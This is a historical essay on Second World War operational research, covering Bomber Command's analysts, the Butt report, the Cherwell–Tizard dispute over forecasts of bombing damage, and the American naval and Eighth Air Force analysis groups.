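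The section suggested considering a new hatch in the rear floor, redesigning the other hatches so they wouldn't jam, and giving crews more practice in emergency drill. So this finding did get into a report, though in mild terms. The account of O'Loughlin's campaign and its failure comes from Dyson's memory.

Harris may not have been the obstacle. The section also wanted to pump nitrogen into fuel tanks, because it believed that a single shot could ignite the vapour in a partly empty tank. The Royal Aircraft Establishment fired one incendiary round into each of two such tanks, and both exploded. Trials and discussions continued until April 1943, when Bomber Command demanded the system for all its four-engined aircraft. The work had the highest priority, yet the first aircraft with the system did not fly on operations until April 1944, and the system still had defects. Few bombers had it by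 the end of the war. A hatch was a simpler change, but it also depended on the people outside the command who designed and built the aircraft.

### Bombers without gun turrets

Smeed and Dyson wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber and reduce the crew from seven to five. Dyson wrote that the lighter, smoother aircraft would have flown 50 miles an hour faster. He considered the turrets useless because gunners rarely saw the fighter that shot them down. According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press the proposal with Harris.

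The possible benefit was large. For illustration, a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour instead of 200 would spend a fifth less time over Germany. If losses fell in proportion, from 5 percent to 4, a crew's chance of finishing its tour would rise from 21 percent to 29. Each lost aircraft would also carry two fewer men. Even if the extra speed gave no protection, the loss rate would have to rise above 7 percent before the change killed more airmen than it saved.

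Without guns and gunners, losses might have risen, since gunners also kept lookout and could warn the pilot to turn away, and German pilots might have attacked more boldly. The Operational Research Section's documented work on gunnery tends to support Dyson, though. Crews in No. 5 Group believed that night fighters turned away when a bomber fired first, and the group encouraged them to fire first. The analysts compared the group's record with No. 1 Group's for four months before the policy began and four months after. They concluded that gunners who were too ready to fire had increased the risk of attack, and that bombers were increasingly hitting one another.

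The section also looked for unnecessary weight. A heavy bomber could carry 18,000 rounds of machine-gun ammunition, weighing more than 1,000 pounds. In 99 percent of combats, 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret, so the section made a modest proposal to keep the gunners but carry 3,000 rounds there instead of up to 10,000.

Removing the turrets called for an operational experiment of the kind Blackett had proposed in 1941. In 2,000 sorties, the command could expect to lose about 100 aircraft at the usual rate, or about 80 if Dyson was right. Chance would typically change either figure by about ten, so the difference would be fairly clear. A hundred modified bombers could have flown that many sorties in 20 raids. There is no sign that anyone proposed such a trial. Dyson, the only witness to Dickins's silence, thought Harris might even have listened.

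### The guns that nobody saw

Some German night fighters carried guns that pointed upwards, a system the Germans called *Schräge Musik*, or "crooked music". The pilot flew underneath a bomber, where its crew could not see him, and fired up into it. Dyson called the failure to provide a defence against these attacks the section's greatest failure. In *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, the third of the recordings, he blamed the scientists' stupidity and said explicitly that the command was not to blame.

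The analysts had some clues. Smeed went to London each week to interview one or two airmen who had escaped from occupied Europe. Most said they never saw a fighter, and that cannon fire suddenly tore their aircraft apart. Dyson thought this should have led the section to the answer, particularly once he had found that experienced crews died as often as beginners. But a fighter approaching from behind in the dark could also surprise a crew, and Smeed could interview only a tiny fraction of the men who had gone down.

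The section interpreted physical evidence well when it had some. In March 1943, an oddly shaped fragment that lodged in a bomber over Essen helped lead the analysts to discover that German anti-aircraft shells were designed to break into pieces of a particular size. By then, every group had trained engineers who inspected damaged aircraft, but they could inspect only those that returned. A gun that usually destroyed its target would therefore leave them little evidence.

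Closer contact with the crews might have helped. Dyson wrote that the command disliked civilians wandering around its squadrons, so most of the analysts stayed in their offices at headquarters. His friend Sebastian Pease was an exception because he was the expert on a navigation system that only a few squadrons used. The official history describes scientists attached to the bomber groups, which suggests that the command was less strict than it seemed to Dyson, who was a junior analyst.

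Dyson said in 1998 that the section found out about the guns only after the war, but in 2006 he wrote that it found out too late to do anything about them. He is the only source for the claim that the guns destroyed thousands of bombers. In either account, Bomber Command could not have ignored a finding about the guns, because nobody had given it one.

### Gee, Oboe and the raids on Essen

The section had more success with the problem of finding targets. Its study of 178 sorties in 1941 showed that on 61 percent of them the navigator never established his position after take-off. Gee, a radio navigation system that came into service in March 1942, let the navigator work out his position from the timing of signals sent by ground stations up to about 300 miles away.

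Gee's readings could be several miles out, so the analysts proposed that a number of aircraft should drop flares over the target together, because the centre of the cluster would typically be closer to the target than a single flare. If each flare was typically three miles out and the errors were independent, the centre of nine flares would typically be 3 ÷ √9 = 1 mile out. A senior air staff officer replied that the proposal was the first detailed paper he had seen on how to use Gee, and that it would be the basis for a programme of experiments (Wakelam, 2011, *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*).

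The section later measured Gee's effect by using photographs to estimate the share of aircraft sent out that had reached the target area. It compared the seven months before Gee with the first five months of its use.

| Targets in Germany | Before Gee | With Gee |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal towns | 33 percent | 44 percent |
| Inland towns outside the Ruhr | 23 percent | 29 percent |

On the inland raids, six more aircraft out of every 100 reached the target area. Most of the target towns lay beyond Gee's range, so it could help crews for only part of the journey. The gain was larger over France and the Low Countries. The earlier period included a winter and the later one did not, which would exaggerate Gee's benefit, but the analysts found an improvement in every kind of weather and moonlight.

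Oboe was much more accurate. Two ground stations measured their distance from an aircraft, kept it on course and told the crew when to release its bombs. But a pair of stations could control only one aircraft at a time, so Oboe seemed useful mainly against small targets such as battleships. Dickins proposed that a few Oboe aircraft should mark a target for the whole force. His colleague G. A. Roberts worked out the details. Headquarters backed the idea strongly, and Oboe's development received the highest priority. In March 1943 Oboe aircraft led a very successful attack on Essen. The section estimated that Oboe raids in the first half of that year were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by the Pathfinder Force, whose crews marked targets for the other bombers. The section was judging an idea from Dickins, its own head, but the damage was visible in photographs that other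 people interpreted.

The scientists also gave the command bad news. In July 1942 they reviewed twelve attacks on Essen and reported that only the most determined crews fought their way to the target, while weaker ones held back. The group captain in charge of operations agreed that the command had proved that its methods didn't work there. Harris ordered the paper sent to the groups and told them to brief crews from it before the next attack on Essen. In January 1943 the section reported that even expert crews sometimes failed to find their targets. It recommended changes to the bomb aimer's compartment and to how the command chose and trained bomb aimers. Harris asked his deputy, Sir Robert Saundby, to fix the technical problems.

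Harris also consulted the scientists himself. Before the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne, he asked how many aircraft would collide, and they had to answer at once. They said no more than one an hour, and a later study found that the raid had lost one aircraft in a collision. He also doubted that pilots gained anything by weaving to avoid anti-aircraft fire over the target. The section concluded that they didn't, and he told every group so in May 1943. After the war he called the value of scientific research "inestimable" and wrote that without the section his command would have learned some lessons through the deaths of its crews.

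Wakelam argued in his 2006 thesis, *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)*, that Harris and his senior officers relied on scientific advice for many important decisions. The wartime minutes support this for navigation and target finding. But Wakelam's approach suits successes better than failures. His book *The Science of Bombing*, according to Gordon's review of the same title, traces a chain of five steps that begins when a commander or staff officer defines a problem and ends when he accepts the scientists' solution. Someone looking for such chains would probably miss a proposal that Smeed made and Dickins never passed on.

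Gordon also complains that Wakelam leans too heavily on a history of the section that appeared under Dickins's name, which accounts for 21 of the first 30 footnotes in one chapter. *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command* (Kelly's History) dates this manuscript to 1945 and puts it at about 700 pages. Dickins wrote in it that Harris and his deputy "always welcomed" frank advice, even when they hadn't asked for it. He was describing his own achievement, so his account deserves as much caution as Dyson's opposite view. The minutes from 1942 and 1943 are better evidence than either, though they date from before Dyson arrived.

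### A warning that Harris acted on late

The best-documented case of neglected advice, which is not one of Dyson's, is a memorandum the analysts sent to headquarters. They had worried for some time that the command's raids followed too regular a pattern. They recommended dividing the bombers into small forces or sending them to the target by two widely separated routes. They also recommended mounting more diversions and no longer dropping markers along the way, since the markers probably helped the Germans more than the bombers.

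Headquarters saw the merit of the new tactics but did not want to change until it was sure the old ones had stopped working. Harris ordered the change early in 1944, after several costly raids, but the command did not follow the new tactics in two attacks that March. It lost 72 of 791 bombers over Berlin and 94 of 795 over Nuremberg. At the usual 5 percent loss rate, it would have lost about 79 in the two raids, so the excess was 87 aircraft, or some 600 men. An unusually strong wind had also disrupted navigation on the Berlin raid, so the old tactics were not the only cause. On other raids, the loss rate fell steadily after the change.

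The analysts were partly responsible for the delay. They had long studied German fighter movements from intercepted wireless traffic, but they did not plot those movements on the same map as the bombers' routes until early 1944. According to the official history, they would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if they had done this earlier.

### Dickins, Harris and the section's remit

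Dyson mainly blamed Dickins, whom he called "spineless", but he saw that Dickins was in a weaker position than Blackett. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on pleasing Harris. Blackett was a famous scientist with a safe university job and could threaten to resign. The admirals also respected him because he had served as a naval officer.

This could well explain what happened to the turret proposal. But Dyson does not claim to have attended Dickins's meetings with Harris, and he probably learned about them from Smeed. The Essen papers show that Dickins's section could criticise the command's results. Perhaps Dickins was willing to tell Harris that the crews were missing their targets, because Harris wanted them to hit, but less willing to tell him that the gunners were a waste of weight. Dyson recalled that the command had a mythology of gallant gunners defending their crewmates,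 and a civilian would have needed some courage to challenge it.

Harris believed that bombing could defeat Germany without an invading army. This belief made him unreceptive to anyone who doubted the whole campaign, and it may have made him slow to give up on Berlin. It does not explain why Bomber Command ignored findings on how to make bombers faster and get more of its trained men back alive, because Harris had every reason to want both.

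The section's remit also mattered. Its usual measure counted bombs and aircraft, so a hatch that saved seven men from a doomed Lancaster would not have improved that measure. But the formal terms told the analysts to find the causes of casualties, and they did study the hatches. The remit had more effect on questions of strategy. The section did not study which kinds of target the command should attack, and none of the 21 chapter titles that the Laurier Military History Archive's *Operational Research in Bomber Command* lists for Dickins's manuscript concerns that choice. A department of the Ministry of Home Security assessed the damage to the German economy. The analysts could therefore report, correctly, that bombing was becoming more accurate without asking whether it was helping to win the war.

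Dyson's other explanation was that Bomber Command's secrecy kept information from critics like Blackett more than from the Germans. Such critics would have been most useful on strategy. Secrecy doesn't explain what happened to the technical findings, because the section regularly worked with the army's research group, the Royal Aircraft Establishment and the radar laboratory.

Dickins had the right to see Harris at any time, but this did not make an unwelcome finding less risky to deliver. Only Dickins had this right, so Smeed could not use it to raise the turret proposal if Dickins chose not to. Harris could not tell from Dickins's silence whether the scientists had no proposal or had one that Dickins was afraid to mention.

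A small change that would have helped was to require Dickins to give Harris a regular list of his staff's proposals, including those Dickins had decided not to support, with a page from the scientist responsible. Harris might have rejected the turret proposal quickly, but he would have known about it and made the decision himself.

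## Did one powerful adviser serve Britain better than many embedded analysts?

Frederick Lindemann, professor of physics at Oxford, could write to the Prime Minister whenever he liked, so he did not depend on anyone like Dickins to pass on his findings. He was an old friend of Winston Churchill, who made him his personal scientific adviser on returning to the Admiralty in 1939 and kept him on after becoming Prime Minister. Lindemann became Lord Cherwell in 1941.

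Cherwell had a small staff of economists and statisticians, the Prime Minister's Statistical Section. According to the Air Ministry's history, nearly a third of his work concerned weapons and other equipment, particularly for air operations and the war against U-boats. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers, *Lindemann Frederick Alexander Vol2* (2024), says that he sent the staff's results to Churchill in personal minutes, which were short official notes, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned.

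Lindemann's rival, Sir Henry Tizard, worked mostly through committees. The two had met in Berlin in 1908 (Snow, 1960, *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*). In 1935 Lindemann joined Tizard's committee on air defence, which was backing radar, and pressed for devices of his own, such as bombs to drop on enemy aircraft. The other members, including Blackett, overruled him, according to The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961). Blackett and A. V. Hill resigned in 1936 because they could not work with Lindemann, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without him. Churchill's rise in 1940 gave Lindemann more influence than any of them, so Blackett was not a neutral observer when he later criticised him.

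### The Butt report

Cherwell did his greatest service in the summer of 1941. He doubted that the RAF's night bombers were hitting their targets, so he told David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to examine the photographs they brought back. Butt had 633 photographs (he rounded the number to 650) from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July. He also read summaries of the operations and reported on 18 August.

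He counted an aircraft as successful if its photograph showed it within five miles of the target. This was a generous test, because a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, and around most targets much of that area was open country. The proportions in his report include only aircraft recorded as having attacked.

| Target or conditions | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
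| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft sent out did not claim to have attacked, so about two in every nine sent out got within five miles of the target. Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), a history blog, rounds this fraction to one in five.

Officers at Bomber Command objected. Sir Richard Peirse, then its commander-in-chief, wrote on the report that such poor bombing could not have caused the damage Britain already knew about. Robert Saundby, his Senior Air Staff Officer, pointed out that the weather had been bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least.

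The sample was large enough. With 600 independent photographs and a true share of one third, the standard error is √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 600) = 0.019, or about two percentage points. Crews on the same raid shared the same weather, so the real margin was wider, but hardly wide enough to make the command look accurate. The choice of crews could have mattered more, but even if the crews without cameras had been one and a half times as accurate, only half of them would have come within five miles. Harris later said that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their best crews, in which case Butt's figure overstated the command's accuracy.

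Cherwell sent the results to Churchill on 2 September. He wrote that however inaccurate the figures were, they showed how badly the RAF needed to improve its navigation. Churchill told Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs went astray, and asked him for proposals. On 11 September, 24 days after the economist's report, Portal replied that the figures might be inaccurate, but admitted that improving night bombing was perhaps the greatest operational problem the RAF faced.

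Butt's result should not have surprised Portal. In October 1940 Peirse had told him that between one in five and one in three of the bombers he commanded found their main target. That December, after 296 aircraft had attacked two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, photographs showed no major damage to either. A new plan to bomb oil plants assumed that half the bombers would find them. Portal still assured Churchill in January 1941 that the plan rested on actual experience.

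So the airmen had much of the evidence but did not give it to Churchill. They were asking him for more bombers at the time and had little reason to volunteer it. Cherwell had no command to defend, and he made sure that Churchill saw the figures. Butt's method was close to the one Blackett described to the Admiralty a month later. An embedded analyst could have done the same work, but would have needed his commander's permission to send it to Churchill.

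### How Cherwell calculated the damage to German housing

There was little point in aiming at a railway yard if crews could not get within five miles of it, so the Air Staff turned to whole towns. In September 1941 it proposed a force of 4,000 bombers to destroy 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants. On 14 February 1942 it ordered Bomber Command to attack the morale of German civilians, and Portal made clear the next day that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or factories.

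The policy was still in danger. The Admiralty wanted long-range aircraft for the war at sea, and on 25 February Sir Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, told Parliament that the government was reviewing its use of heavy bombers. On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a minute with what he called a simple method of estimating what bombing could do:

1. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere showed that one ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
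2. A bomber made about 14 operational flights in its life and carried about three tons each time, so it would drop some 40 tons.
3. If all of this fell on built-up areas, each bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. British factories would produce about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943.
5. If half their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes.

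Ten thousand bombers would carry 400,000 tons of bombs. Half of that, 200,000 tons, would make 20 to 40 million people homeless, at 100 to 200 people a ton. Cherwell added that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. He had little doubt that destruction on this scale would break the Germans' spirit.

Tizard (1942) answered in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. He accepted Cherwell's method but changed most of the numbers.

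| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons carried to Germany | 400,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share landing on the towns | half | at most a quarter |
| Tons landing on the towns | 200,000 | 50,000 |

Tizard began with the official production programme, which came to 8,115 bombers after he subtracted those meant for Coastal Command. In his experience, the factories delivered no more than 85 percent of the planned number. He also noticed that if every bomber flew its 14 operations by mid-1943, all of them would be lost by then and the force would be no larger than when it started. To end with a bigger force, the RAF would have to lose fewer aircraft, so he halved the tonnage.

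Cherwell and Tizard differed most on accuracy. Cherwell's own assistant had found that about two in nine bombers got within five miles of the target, and the Air Staff's plan of the previous September had assumed a quarter. Cherwell assumed half, relying on new equipment. Gee had just come into service, but Tizard pointed out that it had a limited range and would not work for long once the Germans understood it.

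By Tizard's figures, Cherwell's tonnage was four times too high. Snow wrote in *Science and Government*, his 1961 book on the quarrel, that Tizard thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high and that Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. Snow's figure for Tizard may differ because he used another paper or counted differently. Blackett was running operational research at the Admiralty, which wanted some of the same aircraft, but that does not make his arithmetic wrong.

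Neither Cherwell's nor Tizard's figures allowed for bombs that fall on houses already destroyed. If bombs fall at random and would make H people homeless without overlap, the number made homeless among 22 million is 22 million × (1 − e^(−H ÷ 22 million)). Cherwell's 20 to 40 million then becomes 13 to 18 million. Tizard's 50,000 tons would make 5 to 10 million people homeless without overlap, and about 4.5 to 8 million with it. The correction is large, but Cherwell's assumptions about aircraft and accuracy distorted his result more.

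Cherwell hardly defended his figures. He replied that he had only meant to show that bombing could do a lot of damage, and that he had used a round 10,000 partly to spare the Prime Minister the arithmetic. He thought the effect would be catastrophic even on Tizard's figures. Tizard had not denied that, but he thought that devastating German towns might still not end the war.

The evidence on morale was weaker still. Bernal (1961), a physicist who had worked on the effects of bombing, recalled in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61* that a careful survey of Birmingham's citizens had found that raids did not greatly affect their morale or the city's production. Cherwell, he wrote, concluded from this that Britain needed to bomb German cities much more heavily. Heavier raids might have had an effect that lighter ones did not, but the survey could not show that they would.

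### What the bombing achieved

Tizard was right about the date, since Germany fought on for almost two years after mid-1943. The Allied air forces dropped nearly 2.7 million tons of bombs on targets of all kinds across Europe during the war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless. Cherwell had expected 400,000 tons to make about three times as many people homeless.

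A fairer comparison of the forecasts would count only the bombs aimed at German towns. If these made up a quarter of the total, or 675,000 tons, each ton dropped made about 11 people homeless. Cherwell's assumptions imply 50 to 100 for each ton carried to Germany, and Tizard's imply 25 to 50. On this rough estimate, Cherwell's forecast was 4.5 to 9 times too high, and Tizard's was 2 to 4.5 times too high. The comparison is slightly unfair to both men, because later raids often hit towns already in ruins and so made fewer people homeless per ton.

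A more famous claim is that Cherwell's estimate was ten times too high. *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), The Harvard Crimson's account of Snow's second lecture, attributes this figure to the strategic bombing survey. But Solly Zuckerman, who had studied bomb damage during the war, traced it to a lecture by Blackett. In *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61* (1961), written to Cherwell's biographer, he added that the American survey's report on housing contained nothing about Cherwell's error. The figure may be roughly right, but it came from one of Cherwell's opponents and was not an independent finding.

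### Snow against the "scientific overlord"

C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, helped select scientists for war research and knew both men. He began his 1960 Harvard lectures, published the next year, with the claim that in any advanced industrial society, a handful of men make the most important choices in secret, often without understanding what they are choosing. He meant choices about who lives and dies, such as the decision to build the atomic bomb.

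Snow argued that under such conditions a scientist's influence depends on his connections as well as the quality of his evidence. *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960), a newspaper report, describes how he contrasted Tizard's career in the scientific civil service with Lindemann's use of society, Parliament and his friendship with Churchill. If an adviser is the only scientist close to a head of government, nobody there can show that he is wrong. Snow called such a man a "solitary scientific overlord", as Memex's *The culture crosser* notes. On this view, Britain got radar partly because the decision came before Lindemann had power. When Tizard and Blackett later opposed him over bombing, their view was "not only defeated, but squashed".

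The philosopher Stephen Toulmin restated Snow's problem as one about responsible government. In *Scientist-Overlord* (1962), he described political decisions that depend on scientific arguments nobody ever explains to the electorate. This problem would remain even if every adviser were as careful as Tizard.

Snow's account was partial to Tizard. Tizard's family had given him Tizard's papers, and Cherwell, who died in 1957, could not reply. Snow told his audience he had no doubt which of the two had been right. The New York Review of Books complained that Snow's excitement about power sometimes became "novelettish", and gave his portrait of Tizard as an example.

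The events of April 1942 also fit his argument less well than he suggested. Churchill circulated Cherwell's minute to the ministers and service chiefs of the Defence Committee on 9 April, and Tizard had answered it by the 20th. Portal and Sir Archibald Sinclair, the minister responsible for the RAF, called its calculations "simple, clear and convincing" but listed four conditions, including that half the bombs must hit their targets. Tizard told Sinclair that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy. He feared that a force too small to be decisive would take aircraft from the war at sea, and that Britain might lose the war there.

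Churchill then asked a judge, John Singleton, what the bombing was likely to achieve in 6, 12 and 18 months. In his report of 20 May, Singleton set out the uncertainties but could not say which estimates were right. The navy and the RAF went on arguing, and the head of the navy quoted the report to support his case. The government had heard the objections to Cherwell's figures, but it had no one with both the knowledge and the standing to judge between the two sets of calculations.

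### Blackett's regret and Cherwell's defenders

Blackett wrote about the dispute in two essays, "Tizard and the Science of War" (1960) and "Science and Government" (1961). The second largely took Snow's side. In the first, the lecture to which Zuckerman had traced the tenfold error, Blackett confessed to a sense of personal failure and wondered whether he and Tizard could have changed the decision by being more persuasive and lobbying ministers harder. His regret is an argument against relying on embedded analysts alone. He ran a whole department of them, and they gave him good figures but no way to make the War Cabinet accept those figures.

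Before his death, Cherwell had answered Blackett's earlier criticism of the bombing. He said that Blackett's graphs left out the last year of the war, when the Allies dropped two-thirds of their bombs, and that the raids had forced Germany to build fighters instead of bombers, which took five times as many hours of work to build. These are reasonable points about the offensive as a whole, but they don't support a forecast about the middle of 1943.

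The airmen were less precise. In 1961 The Press reported in *R.A.F. Bombing Raids Called “Costly Failure”* that Harris had accused an official historian of starting work with his mind made up. Bennett, the former head of the Pathfinder Force, said it was proved that the raids had taken away the Germans' will to fight. The Spectator's *Our Bombs on Random* made a better argument, that attacking whole towns was at that time the "only alternative to no bombing at all". This was probably true of Germany itself, since Bomber Command could not yet hit anything smaller there at night. But Tizard was asking how many bombers the RAF should keep for that purpose, and the Admiralty had another use for some of them.

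Another defence is that the minute changed little because the Air Staff had already chosen its policy. The dates support this, since the order to attack civilian morale was six weeks old when Cherwell wrote, and Bomber Command had burned much of Lübeck two nights earlier. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage needed with one by the senior airman Arthur Tedder, found only slight differences, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. Baker's directorate had drawn up the plan for 4,000 bombers, so his agreement was a weak check, but it shows Cherwell was repeating what the airmen already thought. Downing, in *Churchill and the scientists*, therefore exaggerates in saying that Cherwell "restarted" the bombing campaign.

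Cherwell's minute still mattered because it gave ministers a confident forecast from a scientist the Prime Minister trusted. The Defence Committee never formally approved the February order, and ministers were under pressure to move bombers elsewhere. The offensive would probably have continued without the minute, since the Air Staff believed by then that reversing the policy would disrupt the whole production programme. But a minister who saw Tizard's figure of 50,000 tons first might have been more willing to give Coastal Command the aircraft it wanted.

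### Comparing the two arrangements

Cherwell had far greater reach than any section. He could get a finding to Churchill in days. He could also compare the claims of different commands, which was hard for a section loyal to one commander.

Cherwell was worse placed than the embedded analysts to catch his own mistakes. Larnder's rule that officers comment on a draft could weaken criticism, but a similar check might have helped Cherwell, since anyone at the Ministry of Aircraft Production could have told him that 10,000 bombers was too many. His minute went first to a Prime Minister who could not check it. Tizard replied three weeks later, after Sinclair and Portal had praised it.

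Cherwell's errors also had to do with the fact that he was making a forecast. His minute applied results from a few raids on English towns to attacks that he himself put at ten times the scale of those on Hull. Blackett's method, which was to estimate the effect of a small change to an existing operation, would not have justified extrapolating that far. Butt measured what had already happened, and the officers who disliked his result could look at the same photographs.

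The comparison is closer on independence. Cherwell owed nothing to Bomber Command, so he could order the Butt report. But his position depended entirely on Churchill, and nothing in it protected Churchill from Cherwell's enthusiasms. He also got on badly with many officers. In a review of a book about Tizard, The Spectator (1965) wrote that Tizard, unlike Cherwell, understood men of action and won their affection. That matters because a scientific adviser needs officers to tell him what is going wrong.

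The Air Ministry tried something between one powerful adviser and many embedded analysts when it appointed Sir George Thomson in November 1943, 19 months after Cherwell's minute. As the Air Staff's spokesman on scientific matters, he could draw on the findings of the sections in the commands, and he was senior enough to take those findings to the officers who made policy.

He also had equals on the Joint Technical Warfare Committee, which began work that month and included the scientific advisers of all three services alongside senior officers. Thomson said that it should supply definite pieces of data and not try "to fight a General's battle for him". If such a committee had existed in March 1942, Blackett and the Air Ministry's own adviser could have examined Cherwell's production figures and his assumption about accuracy before any minister relied on them. But Churchill would have had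 to send them to the committee, and Thomson, who answered to the Air Staff, would have found it awkward to tell ministers that the Air Staff's main policy rested on a bad estimate.

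## What did the American groups copy and what did they change?

Blackett's memorandum was in use in Boston in March 1942, six months after his talk to the Admiralty. German submarines were sinking ships along the American coast, and Captain W. D. Baker was running a new anti-submarine unit for the US Atlantic Fleet. On 16 March he wrote to the navy's Coordinator of Research and Development to ask for a staff of analysts. His request created the Operations Research Group, whose final wartime account, the *ORG Summary Report* (1945), reprints the letter.

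Baker quoted two passages from what he called an RAF Coastal Command memorandum. The first repeats almost word for word Blackett's argument about probability and about able officers having no time for analysis. The second recommends a staff of eminent scientists and people chosen for analytic ability, such as "gifted mathematicians, lawyers, chess players", all of whom should spend part of their time at operational stations. It also says that a section that only produced routine statistics would have very limited value.

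Baker did not quote the rule that a section's head should answer directly to the commander-in-chief. He wanted ten men for his own unit, five for statistics and five for analysis, so that it could tell the commander-in-chief such basic things as how many hours aircraft had flown on patrol and how many submarines they had sighted. He also had a motive that Blackett had no reason to mention. The Americans were relying on British analyses, and Baker doubted that they should accept a foreign service's conclusions when they could not check them.

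### On loan to the navy

Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set up the group that spring with a team of seven. It became the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group (ASWORG). In June most of it moved to Washington and joined the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, commander-in-chief of the US Fleet. HistoryNet calls this a stunning reversal of precedent for the US Navy.

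The navy did not employ these scientists. Baker had asked for help from the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that developed weapons. Its parent agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), supplied the scientists through a contract with Columbia University that lasted less than two years.

| From | Who employed the analysts | Whom they worked for |
|---|---|---|
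| April 1942 | Columbia University, under contract to OSRD | Baker's unit, then King's headquarters |
| 1943 | Columbia University, under contract to OSRD | Tenth Fleet, the part of King's headquarters that ran the anti-submarine war |
| January 1944 | OSRD, through its Office of Field Service | Tenth Fleet |
| October 1944 | OSRD, through its Office of Field Service | Readiness Division of King's headquarters |

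Around the start of 1946 the navy made a new contract with MIT, so the analysts again worked through a university rather than directly for the service they studied.

Outside employment presumably gave the analysts some protection, because no naval officer controlled their pay or promotion and most could expect to return to a university or a company after the war. But OSRD also developed equipment they had to judge. Its Division 6, which arranged the Columbia contract, expected the group to help its laboratories decide what to work on. The RAF's analysts had a similar problem with the Ministry of Aircraft Production. The group's move to the Office of Field Service in 1944 reduced the conflict, since the analysts no longer came under a division that developed weapons, though OSRD was still their ultimate employer.

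The contract had less effect on who directed the work. In August 1945 King described the scientists as under contract to OSRD but "assigned to and responsible to" him. By then he had about seventy scientists and an annual budget of about $800,000 for them.

### One group for many commands

Unlike Coastal Command's section, Morse's group worked on a problem, the submarine war, wherever American forces were fighting it. In 1942 and 1943 it had members at naval headquarters in New York, Miami, Newfoundland and Trinidad. It also worked for the Army Air Forces, which flew many of the anti-submarine patrols until the navy took them over in late summer 1943. As enemy submarines became less of a threat, the group added sections on naval aviation, American submarines, amphibious landings and anti-aircraft fire.

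The central office was partly a British idea, since Blackett's department at the Admiralty was also one. But the Americans did far more field work, which took up more than half of their effort in the first year and more than a third over the whole war. According to CNA, the research organisation that grew out of the group, the group had placed 43 analysts in 15 commands by the end of the war.

Analysts in New York and Miami worked closely with the operations officer, saw detailed operational records and helped plan new operations. At Casablanca, analysts helped lay out a barrier across the Strait of Gibraltar, with destroyers and with aircraft carrying radar and magnetic detectors. The group reported that the barrier trapped three submarines and kept many more out of the Mediterranean. One analyst went on a submarine's war patrol, and another spent several weeks on ships off Okinawa during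 the worst of the suicide attacks.

Morse and his former deputy, the chemist George Kimball, recommended in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) that people move between the field and Washington about every six months. They thought that headquarters workers lost touch with reality if they never went to the front, and that much of what people learned there could not be written down. Field commanders often objected to losing a good analyst, and a commander with his own section, as in the RAF, could have kept him. Morse and Kimball thought rotation was worth the local displeasure.

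Rotation may also have discouraged the loyalty to one command that Larnder expected. An American analyst who expected to move on in six months had less reason to take his commander's side in quarrels, but he also had less time to win the commander's trust.

The Washington office also became the keeper of the navy's records. In 1942 it obtained IBM machines and began putting the official reports of sightings, attacks and sinkings on punched cards. By the summer of 1945 the cards held practically all the important data on the naval war. This gave the analysts a stronger position than permission to look at someone else's files would have, because officers who wanted the figures had to come to them. The group's list of papers also includes a February 1943 study of the headquarters' own daily submarine estimate. So the analysts could examine at least some finished intelligence, although it isn't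 clear from the title whether they knew how the navy had obtained it.

### Lawyers at the Eighth Air Force

The Eighth Air Force, the American heavy bomber force in Britain, copied a different British section, the one Basil Dickins ran at Bomber Command. A member of General Ira Eaker's staff discussed the idea with Dickins in May 1942, and two lawyers and four scientists arrived that October. According to the RAF history, they first joined Dickins's section to learn the work, and one of his staff, E. A. Lovell, was assigned to help them. They then moved to the Eighth Air Force's headquarters, and the two sections stayed in close contact for the rest of the war.

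One of the lawyers, John Harlan, ran the section and later became a justice of the US Supreme Court. Appointing a lawyer was consistent with the British model, since Blackett's memorandum had specifically recommended lawyers. The naval group took up his other suggestions. Its recruits included actuaries from the six largest American insurance companies and a champion chess player, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*. In Washington, General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, had a separate Committee of Operations Analysts that also included both lawyers and scientists, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* notes.

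The Eighth's analysts were civilians on a commanding general's staff, much as Blackett had proposed, although the RAF history gives Harlan the rank of colonel. That history does not name their employer. They belonged to one command, so no central office like Morse's could recall them or send them elsewhere.

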